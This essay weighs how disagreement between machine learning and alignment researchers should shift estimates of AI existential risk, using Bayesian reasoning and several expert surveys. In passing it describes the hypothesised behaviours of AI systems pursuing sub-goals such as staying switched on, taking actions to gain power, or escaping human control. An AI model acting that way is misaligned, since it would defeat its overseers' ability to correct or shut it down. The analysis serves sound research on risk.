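# When disagreement from a distrusted expert community is evidence about AI risk

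## The disagreement, and how an opinion can be evidence

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about whether it could destroy humanity. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts it at effectively zero. The danger they disagree about is usually called existential risk from AI, meaning the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that both critics and proponents switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without distinguishing them, so two people who give different numbers may be answering different questions.

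Most people who need an estimate of AI risk can't work one out from scratch, so they rely on experts, who belong to groups that often distrust each other's judgement. An alignment researcher who hears a machine learning professor dismiss the risk has to decide whether to lower their own estimate, keep it or (as some would argue) raise it. The professor faces the same decision when the alignment researcher expresses alarm.

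### The two communities

Machine learning researchers publish on AI systems or build them, and most do not work on catastrophic risk. Alignment researchers try to make advanced AI systems act as people intend and to keep those systems from causing a catastrophe. Their field developed partly outside universities, and much of its early writing appeared on LessWrong, an online forum founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought its arguments to a wider public.

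The two groups overlap a good deal. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists among them the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, machine learning researchers who hold the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

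Safety research has also moved into the mainstream conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted by the three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total to 8.3%. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the project could retrieve, only 150 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. That is a lower bound, since the search missed some affiliations, but most of the growth seems to come from people outside the dedicated organisations. Publishing a safety paper doesn't necessarily mean a researcher is worried about extinction. The category includes a lot of work on how neural networks compute their answers and on how to stop users tricking them, and a researcher can do either without having a view on extinction.

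Machine learning researchers are also divided among themselves. Some study AI ethics, meaning harms such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, and a few of the sharpest critics of existential-risk talk come from that field. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) mapped 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp. The figure covers only those two camps, so it doesn't measure how separate alignment researchers are from machine learning as a whole. But it suggests that people can attend the same conferences for years and seldom work together.

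### Why each side distrusts the other

The most common complaint among alignment researchers is that the others have not studied the problem. Field tested this by asking 111 respondents, mostly academics, how well they knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. This is a central step in the case for existential risk, but 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Respondents who knew the terms better tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

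This supports the complaint, though less strongly than it first appears. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Opinion could also affect familiarity, since people who find a subject silly don't read up on it. When Field had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but we would expect a bigger change if ignorance fully explained their opinions. The sample is also limited, since about one in ten of those emailed replied and only ten or so respondents were safety researchers. Those safety researchers knew a little less than the others about standard machine learning, so they could also be accused of not having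 done the reading.

Alignment researchers also say that their opponents have a motive to dismiss the risk, because people whose salaries and reputations depend on building AI systems have something to lose by concluding that the systems are dangerous. Critics make much the same charge in return. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the extinction warnings as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that such warnings had driven up investment and found none. They also point out that many signers of the 2023 statement had no stake in the industry.

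The other main complaint from machine learning researchers is that the worry is speculative or rests on a misunderstanding of the technology. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the idea that AI might escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Several of Field's respondents were blunter. One wrote of the passage they had been given: "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected that language models have no motivations or objectives.

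These objections seldom come with a full argument. Swoboda and colleagues observe that the critics' case appears mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and that hardly any scholarly work develops it rigorously. If the critics had written out their reasoning, a reader could check it without considering who wrote it. Often the reader knows only that a knowledgeable person is unconvinced, and has to decide how much weight to give that.

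Some people inside the alignment community have asked this about themselves. One LessWrong (LW) user did so in a post about AI's effect on the world this century, titled *How seriously should we take the hypothesis that LW is just wrong*. A comment by another user, 1a3orn, about why machine learning engineers see little reason to engage with arguments for a high chance of doom, prompted the post. 1a3orn wrote that, seen from a distance, the alignment field has longstanding disagreements about basic matters, its theories have mostly failed to produce concrete predictions that differ from what everyone else expects, and it will carry on however well anyone criticises one part of it. 1a3orn acknowledged that these impressions might be misleading, and continued, "But I do think that it is evidence, and not-weak evidence".

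The post then divides the worry into three questions: how likely it is that AI has no great impact by 2100, how likely it is that AI has a massive impact but ordinary machine learning techniques are enough to align it, and how well the forum's own habits of reasoning work. Dismissal by outsiders is better evidence on some of these questions than on others. Whether ordinary techniques are enough is close to machine learning researchers' daily work, so their opinion on it could be informative. If an engineer keeps away because the field looks unhealthy, that may be a fair reason to trust the forum's reasoning less. It is a much less direct sign that the risk is small, because the engineer has not examined the risk.

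### Prior, odds and likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, applies to an opinion just as it applies to a barometer reading. It needs two inputs. One is the prior, the probability before the opinion arrives. The other is the likelihood ratio: how probable the opinion is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the chance for a claim divided by the chance against it, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. Then

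posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose it rains on one day in five, and a forecaster says "rain" before 75% of wet days and 25% of dry ones. Her forecast of rain has a likelihood ratio of 75/25, or 3, so it raises the odds of rain from 1:4 to 3:4, and the chance from 20% to 43%. A second forecaster says "rain" before half of wet days and half of dry ones. A third says it before 25% of wet days and 75% of dry ones.

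| Forecaster | Says "rain" before wet days | Says "rain" before dry days | Ratio of "rain" | Chance of rain after "rain" | Chance of rain after "dry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 75% | 25% | 3 | 43% | 8% |
| Uninformative | 50% | 50% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Anti-reliable | 25% | 75% | 1/3 | 8% | 43% |

The same categories apply to groups of experts. An informative group is more likely to assert a claim when it is true than when it is false. An uninformative group is equally likely to assert it either way, so its assertions should not change a listener's estimate. An anti-reliable group is more likely to assert the claim when it is false, so its assertions are evidence against the claim. Forum writers sometimes call members of uninformative groups "zero-information" experts and members of anti-reliable groups "negative-information" experts. If machine learning researchers are informative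 about existential risk, their dismissals should lower an alignment researcher's estimate of that risk, but if they are anti-reliable, their dismissals should raise it.

The distinction between noise and inversion comes from formal work on testimony. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two models of an unreliable source. In the first, the source in effect tosses a coin, so its word is at worst uninformative. In the second, a source can be so unreliable that its word is evidence for the opposite, as when a used-car dealer recommends one of two cars and the customer concludes that the other is better. Whether anyone should treat a whole research community like the dealer is a separate, harder question.

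The coin-tossing model also shows that an opinion can be evidence even when the listener mostly distrusts the person giving it. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the forecaster knows tomorrow's weather perfectly and that she tosses a fair coin. The listener should then expect her to say "rain" before 75% of wet days (all of the half where she knows, plus half of the rest) and before 25% of dry ones. This is the informative forecaster in the table, with a ratio of 3. If the listener is instead 90% sure she tosses a coin, the ratio is still 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, and a forecast of "rain" raises the chance of rain only slightly, from 20% to 23%.

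### Constant bias

A group can be consistently biased and still be useful. Imagine a weather forecaster whose percentages are always 15 points too high, so that she announces 35% when the chance is 20% and 75% when it is 60%. This is a constant bias, an error that always has the same size and direction. Her forecasts still rise when the actual chance rises, and a listener who knows about the bias can subtract 15 points to get the correct figure. Ignoring her would therefore be a mistake, though a smaller one than treating her high forecasts as evidence that the chance is low.

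Real biases are less uniform. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of the American broadcaster's forecasts for 42 places. Its same-day forecasts gave an average 23% chance of rain, but rain fell 18% of the time, a bias of about five points. Most of the error was in the low forecasts. When the channel forecast a 20% chance, rain fell only 5.5% of the time, while forecasts between 40% and 90% needed no correction. Subtracting five points from every forecast would have made the accurate ones worse while removing little of the error from the others. Even so, someone with the record could have learned a lot from the forecasts by adjusting each level separately.

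Bias does more damage when the source answers only yes or no. Young and de-Wit (2025), in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, describe a politician who keeps defending party policies that turned out to be disasters. A listener who attributed this to simple unreliability would expect the politician to be wrong about the next case too, and so to criticize a party policy that had worked. But the politician praises that policy as well. In their model, a completely biased source says whatever suits its side, true or false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. A strong enough slant therefore makes a yes-or-no answer uninformative rather than anti-reliable. The same slant on a numerical estimate might only shift the number, and a listener could shift it back. This is a reason to ask a distrusted group for probabilities rather than verdicts about AI risk, provided that someone can estimate the size of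 the shift.

### Being right, tracking the truth and adding something new

Arguments about whether to trust a group tend to confuse three questions: whether the group is usually right, whether its opinion varies with the truth, and whether its opinion adds anything to what people already know. People ask the first when they need answers to the other two. Meteorologists have long separated the first question from the second. *Forecast verification*, a guide from an international working group of meteorologists (JWGFVR), lists accuracy (how close forecasts come to what happened), association (how strongly forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together) and bias as separate properties.

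The classic case is from 1884, when Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts for the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the counts. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. But those forecasts would have been useless. They would have been the same whether or not a tornado was coming, so their likelihood ratio is 1. Finley forecast a tornado before 28 of the 51 tornadoes and on 72 of the 2,752 occasions without one, which gives a ratio of about 21. His warning raised the chance of a tornado from under 2% to 28%, so his forecasts were far more informative despite being less accurate.

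Because catastrophes are rare, a community's record on past scares doesn't by itself show that it can judge AI risk. A community that had dismissed every technological scare of the past century would have been right nearly every time, even if it couldn't recognise a real danger. Likewise, one correct warning isn't evidence of good judgement if the community warns about everything.

Finley's table also shows that a source's alarms can be much stronger evidence than its reassurances. His "tornado" multiplied the odds of a tornado by 21, while his "no tornado" only roughly halved them. He said "no tornado" before 45% of tornadoes and on 97% of the other occasions, a ratio of about 0.46. If machine learning researchers also seldom raise alarms, which would need to be established with evidence, their dismissals of AI risk should lower a listener's estimate of it a little, and their endorsements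 should raise it a lot.

An opinion adds little if the listener has already used the information behind it. Suppose the informative forecaster gets her view entirely from a barometer that the listener has already read and taken into account. Her "rain" then has a ratio of 1 for this listener, though it could still be informative to someone else. For a listener who hasn't read the barometer, two forecasters who both rely on it count as one. Multiplying their ratios to get 9 would raise the chance of rain to 69%, when the evidence supports only 43%. In the same way, an alignment researcher who has already weighed a standard objection learns little from the hundredth person to repeat it, except perhaps that the weighing may have gone wrong. A machine learning researcher who has trained large systems for ten years may be drawing on experience that never made it into any paper, which would be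 new information.

Before using the opinion of a group they distrust, a person should find out what the group believes, because its best-known members may not be typical. Then they should examine the distrust. If its only ground is that the group disagrees with them, they cannot also use it to discount the disagreement. If the distrust is still justified, they have to decide whether it supports a ratio near 1 or below 1, since only a ratio below 1 justifies moving the opposite way. Past forecasts offer some check on how far either side's opinions vary with the truth, and knowing what a speaker stands to gain or lose helps in deciding whether to give a particular statement more or less weight. Next, they should combine the group's estimate with those of other groups, allowing for shared sources and for how well betting against experts has worked in the past. The multiplication comes last,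 and an alignment researcher and a machine learning researcher should do it by the same rules.

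## Finding out what machine learning researchers believe

Most machine learning researchers don't dismiss the risk from AI, but people who ask how far to change their own views in response to such a dismissal often haven't checked. The impression that the field is dismissive comes largely from a few famous people, such as LeCun, whose estimate of effectively zero isn't typical. When surveys asked thousands of his colleagues, the typical answer was a small probability, but not one that most people would ignore if it concerned a bridge or a vaccine.

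### Asking for a probability

The main source for such probabilities is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research organisation AI Impacts first ran in 2016. In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 answered. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

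AI Impacts asked all respondents to assume that there will eventually be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Some 58% of respondents gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%.

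Each respondent also answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this gave a median of 5%, and 47% of them gave at least 10%. Those asked for the probability that AI advances would cause it within 100 years also gave a median of 5%, and 41% gave at least 10%. Those asked about human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause gave a median of 10%, and 51% gave at least 10%.

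Those answers are slightly inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways combined. Naming a mechanism may make the outcome easier to imagine. But the doubling of the median exaggerates the inconsistency. People answer in round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% until half the group answers 10% or more, and then it jumps. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%.

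While 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most respondents (70%) wanted society to give higher priority to research aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI, up from 49% in 2016. Respondents also read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally didn't think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

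That last answer is closer to where the two communities disagree, and so are the answers to a question about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. For ten of the traits, the median respondent gave at least an even chance. The exception was taking actions to attain power, which is central to many alignment researchers' case for extinction risk. A typical machine learning researcher therefore seems to accept that the problem is real and hard, but to doubt that it is urgent or that it will take the form alignment researchers most fear.

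ESPAI also contains some evidence of dismissal. AI Impacts asked to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of the respondents, 44% answered "to a large extent" and another 11% answered "almost entirely". The question doesn't specify whose concerns or which risks it means, so these answers aren't necessarily about alignment researchers. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the general public. A respondent could also believe that most people's concerns rest on misunderstandings and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

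A sizeable group of researchers put the risk low. While 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 42% gave it less. Grace and colleagues cite two other surveys that suggest lower estimates. In 2019, researchers who had published at two of the same conferences gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2%. In 2022, 64% of respondents who had published in computational linguistics disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. "Plausibly" is vague, and someone who would put the probability at 3% might well disagree with the statement. Still, the 64% is evidence against the claim that the field as a whole is worried.

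AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024 but doesn't appear to have published the results. Its *FAQ* on its methods, from around the time of the journal publication, described them as "coming soon", and a reader has since posted a comment asking about them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models the ESPAI extinction question and still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. The most detailed probabilities from machine learning researchers are therefore three years old.

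### Asking for the greatest worry

A team at University College London (UCL) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had posted papers in four AI categories on the preprint server arXiv. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into about fifty groups. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Most respondents (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them.

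This 3% isn't directly comparable to ESPAI's 5%, because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability given by the median respondent. Suppose 100 researchers all believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, and also that it is already flooding the internet with false information. If asked for their greatest worry, all 100 might name misinformation, in which case the share naming extinction would be 0%.

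AI Impacts asked some ESPAI respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern. So the same group gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction and a list of worries much like the one from UCL.

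The two findings are compatible but in some tension. A 5% chance of everyone dying is, by most ways of counting, far worse than a certainty of more misinformation. If people firmly believed the 5% figure and weighed worries by expected harm, more than 3% should have named extinction. Either they weigh worries in some other way, such as by how soon the harm will arrive or whether they can do anything about it, or many of them seldom think about the 5% figure except when asked. We can't tell from the answers which explanation is right. If many of them do seldom think about it, each answer contains less information than a considered forecast would.

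The 3% also depends on how the UCL team drew its categories. Existential risk took 3.4% of answers before rounding, but alignment and control had a separate category with 4.0%, and disempowerment had another with 1.0%. ESPAI's extinction questions covered all three, since they asked about severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and one named loss of control as the cause. The UCL team allowed up to three categories per answer, so some answers may be counted more than once, and the combined share is between 4.0% and 8.4%. An unspecified "safety" category would add at most 1.6 points. Even the highest total is a small minority, but it is about as large as the share for malicious use, the most common worry.

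The 87% figure also combines two answers. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are roughly equal, and 9% said the risks are greater. So a third of the respondents thought the risks were about as large as the enormous benefits AI promises. Someone who expects large benefits and a small chance of catastrophe could sincerely choose any of the three answers.

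About half of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the team left undefined, is inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%), and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). Respondents may therefore disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about whether very capable AI is coming at all.

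### Who answered and who didn't

Neither team heard from most of the people it wrote to. If those who answered hold different opinions from those who didn't, the results have non-response bias, which a larger sample would not fix.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which is the share of the 99,516 people invited who started the survey (7,595). This isn't an error, because the team followed a polling standard that counts partial answers as responses. But only 5.3% of those invited completed the survey (5,318), and the findings are based on 4.3% (4,260). The team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys, and says that it kept only people who had also ticked a consent box.

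ESPAI's published response rate of 15% is the 2,778 people who answered anything divided by the 18,459 working email addresses. UCL's rate of 5.3% is completed surveys divided by all invitations. Calculated that way, ESPAI's rate is 13.2% (2,650 of 20,066), about two and a half times UCL's. AI Impacts paid respondents $50, after a trial in which people offered money responded at a much higher rate, and sent at least four reminders. The UCL team offered no payment and sent two reminders.

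Even a 15% response rate leaves a lot of room for bias. If every silent researcher would have given less than 5% to an extremely bad outcome, the share giving 5% or more would fall from 58% of respondents to about 9% of everyone contacted. The size of the bias depends on how strongly opinion affected the decision to answer. If researchers who gave the worst outcome at least 5% were about 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest, which is entirely possible, they would make up only half of the whole population, and the true median could easily be 3% or 4%. But if only one researcher in five holds such a view, about 43% of that group must have answered, compared with 8% of everyone else.

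It is hard to see how such a large difference could have arisen. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, so most people couldn't have opted out because of it until they saw the questions, and few left then. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, and AI Impacts notes that human extinction first came up on the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought little about them gave the same median of 5%.

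Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Highly cited researchers and researchers in Asia were also under-represented. The shortage of researchers in Asia, at least, probably made the results less alarming, because respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment. Because these checks used only public information, they can't show whether people irritated by talk of AI doom were less likely to respond. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a quick way to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them objected to what they thought such surveys lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

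The UCL team reports no comparable test, and acknowledges that people interested in its questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. This matters less for its main finding, because even if researchers whose greatest worry is extinction were only a third as likely to answer as others, their true share would still be under 10%. The 87% is easier to doubt, because researchers who are enthusiastic about AI, or tired of hearing it criticised, might have been more willing to fill in a survey about it.

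Both samples include relatively few industry researchers. ESPAI's respondents included fewer than its invitation list would predict, and 77% of UCL's worked in universities or research organisations. It is unclear whether this makes the surveys understate or overstate concern about AI. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, interviewed people in industry and academia about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Interviewees said that leading companies discuss it regularly at the highest level, whereas academics discuss it less and are more sceptical, which would suggest that the surveys understate concern. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that respondents in firms were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which would suggest the opposite. Both observations could be correct, because most firms that employ AI researchers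 aren't building the most advanced models.

### What the two teams object to in each other's work

O'Donovan and colleagues think ESPAI asked the wrong kind of question. In their view, it treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and asking for a probability hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion in a scientific field and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised the framing of the extinction questions and connected the survey with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity.

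Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both finance work on AI risk, paid for the survey. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please anyone, because money for such work has been easy to find, and that it spent much of the grant on paying respondents to reduce bias. In 2022 it also varied the logos and affiliations on its invitations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a prominent alignment organisation. Response rates were similar across the logos, though AI Impacts admits that this wasn't a careful experiment. The link to funders is a good reason to read the questions closely, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong. AI Impacts has published the anonymised data, so anyone who thinks they are wrong can look for the fault.

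The objection to probabilities is stronger, because ESPAI's own results show how much wording affects answers. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. For every *occupation*, which means nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. The effect was even larger in a different study, which asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". If wording swayed machine learning researchers as much, their median estimate of 5% would mean very little.

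AI Impacts doubts that they are. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million, but felt they had to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. It also seems unlikely that the many people who answered 10% or 50% were all trying to express a tiny number. And researchers who had thought more about the subject, and so had presumably come across other examples of rare events, gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody seems to have run the experiment on machine learning researchers. It would be cheap and would settle more than further argument about response rates.

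AI Impacts criticizes the UCL survey's sampling. It puts the response rate at 4%, says that the team wasn't transparent about how it chose the survey population, and notes the excluded fifth and the lack of any effort to measure non-response bias. The transparency complaint is now somewhat weaker, because the 2026 paper names the four arXiv categories and the dates, and explains that the team drew the invited authors at random from its list. The other complaints still hold. AI Impacts doesn't mention that the open question asked for only one worry, so the results don't show anyone's second. A researcher who puts extinction at 20% and mass unemployment at 90% might appear in the results only as someone worried about jobs.

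The two teams also want different things from the answers. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team describes its own work and says the responses are valuable for showing how researchers currently perceive risk, not for predicting it. The 3% is then a fact about researchers' attention, and citing it as evidence that extinction is unlikely puts it to a use the team disclaims. Grace and colleagues are cautious too, and say that researchers' predictions shouldn't be treated as a reliable guide to the truth. AI Impacts makes a more modest claim, that the survey shows many people were wrong to assume that nobody who works on AI is worried.

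AI Impacts also concedes that its questions combine extinction with severe disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying. Some respondents wrote in other disasters. Headlines usually miss this, but "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" overstates the result.

### Forecasting panels and safety leaders

Two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, asked for probabilities in a more structured way. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), domain experts forecast and debated alongside superforecasters, generalists who had forecast accurately in past tournaments. According to Grace and colleagues, the median AI expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Experts on nuclear and biological risks gave 2%, and people who study existential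 risk in general gave 4.75%.

The 3% is lower than ESPAI's 5%, but it covers a narrower outcome that excludes disempowerment, and the group was so small that the 95% confidence interval for the median runs from 0.5% to 10%. The organisers also recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, so the experts weren't a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts across all fields had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between AI experts and superforecasters could therefore reflect knowledge of AI, membership of a community worried about existential risk, or both.

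The institute's newer project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public several times a year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. Forecasters estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which, within a five-year period, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive. They gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. By 2050 the figures were 1% and 5%.

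LEAP's outcome differs from ESPAI's and the XPT's. A disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would count in LEAP but not in the other two. A peaceful and permanent loss of human control would count in ESPAI but not in LEAP. So comparing the medians of 2% and 10% with ESPAI's 5% doesn't show whether expert opinion has risen or fallen.

They do show how much a risk estimate can depend on expectations about speed. Suppose the two scenarios were the only possibilities, and two people both accepted the panel's figures for 2100. If one gave rapid progress a one in eight chance and the other gave it a three in four chance, their overall risk estimates would be 3% and 8%. They would disagree only about how fast AI will improve, though they would seem to disagree about whether it is dangerous. An alignment researcher who hears a low number from a machine learning researcher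 should therefore ask what kind of AI that person had in mind.

The organisers of a February 2026 summit for people who lead work on existential risk surveyed the attendees, 59 of whom agreed to let their answers be shared. The median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the typical ESPAI respondent's.

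The comparison is rougher than it seems. The summit question didn't mention AI, so it covered every cause. One respondent attributed most of their figure to events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

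One critic complained that the organisers had chosen people who already shared the same views, had given them essays by central figures in that circle, and would now present the results as the consensus of the field. He guessed that this circle accounts for about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any. But the organisers agreed that the group leans towards people who had already decided that the risks deserve their careers. People who look into AI risk and conclude that it is 0.1% rarely go on to lead safety organisations, so even a perfect survey of safety leaders would find high estimates. Selection also lowers estimates among machine learning researchers, though less strongly, because some people who become very worried leave the field for safety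 work or never join it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much selection can change a survey result. The study adapted ESPAI's extinction question for the audience at a Harvard talk on AI existential risk. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, while ESPAI respondents had averaged 16.2% on the original question. The paper attributes the difference mainly to who chose to come, along with changes in the wording, a switch to answers in ranges and the passage of more than two years. The audience was not a sample of experts, but a poll of any self-selected group, including signers of letters and readers of a forum, has the same selection problem.

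| Survey | Population | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | 2,778 authors at six AI venues | October 2023 | Chance that high-level machine intelligence is extremely bad for humanity in the long run | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| ESPAI | The same people, in three random groups | October 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% (any time), 5% (within 100 years), 10% (through loss of control) |
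| UCL | 3,718 written answers from authors of AI preprints | June to July 2024 | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
| UCL | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | June to July 2024 | Balance of risks and benefits | 87% say benefits are greater or equal |
| XPT | 88 superforecasters and 74 experts in several fields | 2022 | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts |
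| LEAP, wave 9 | AI experts on a standing panel | May to June 2026 | Chance by 2100 that AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% after slow progress, 10% after rapid progress |
| Summit survey | 59 leaders in work on existential risk | February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |

### Whether opinion has moved

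Both large surveys of machine learning researchers are old by the standards of the field. The UCL paper came out in March 2026, but its respondents answered in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had arrived. Earlier results don't clearly show how opinion responds to progress. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, ESPAI respondents moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence thirteen years earlier. Yet their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016.

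Researchers' views show some signs of change since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In ESPAI 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said that faster progress would. The two figures don't measure a trend, because the later question was about what should happen and the earlier one about what would be reassuring, but they are consistent with growing support for slower development.

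In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signers ask the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatures show that at least that many people inside the companies were willing to endorse the warning publicly, but they don't show what share of their colleagues would have refused. And since the statement gives no probability, someone who puts the risk at 2% could have signed it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%.

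For now, a reasonable working figure for machine learning researchers is a median probability of about 5% for an outcome as bad as extinction or permanent disempowerment, with a plausible range from 2% to 10%. An alignment researcher whose own estimate is 25% disagrees widely with that group, putting the odds at 1 to 3 rather than 1 to 19. But most of the group takes the possibility seriously, so their disagreement is different evidence than it would be if they put the risk at zero.

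### A checklist for reading a survey of experts

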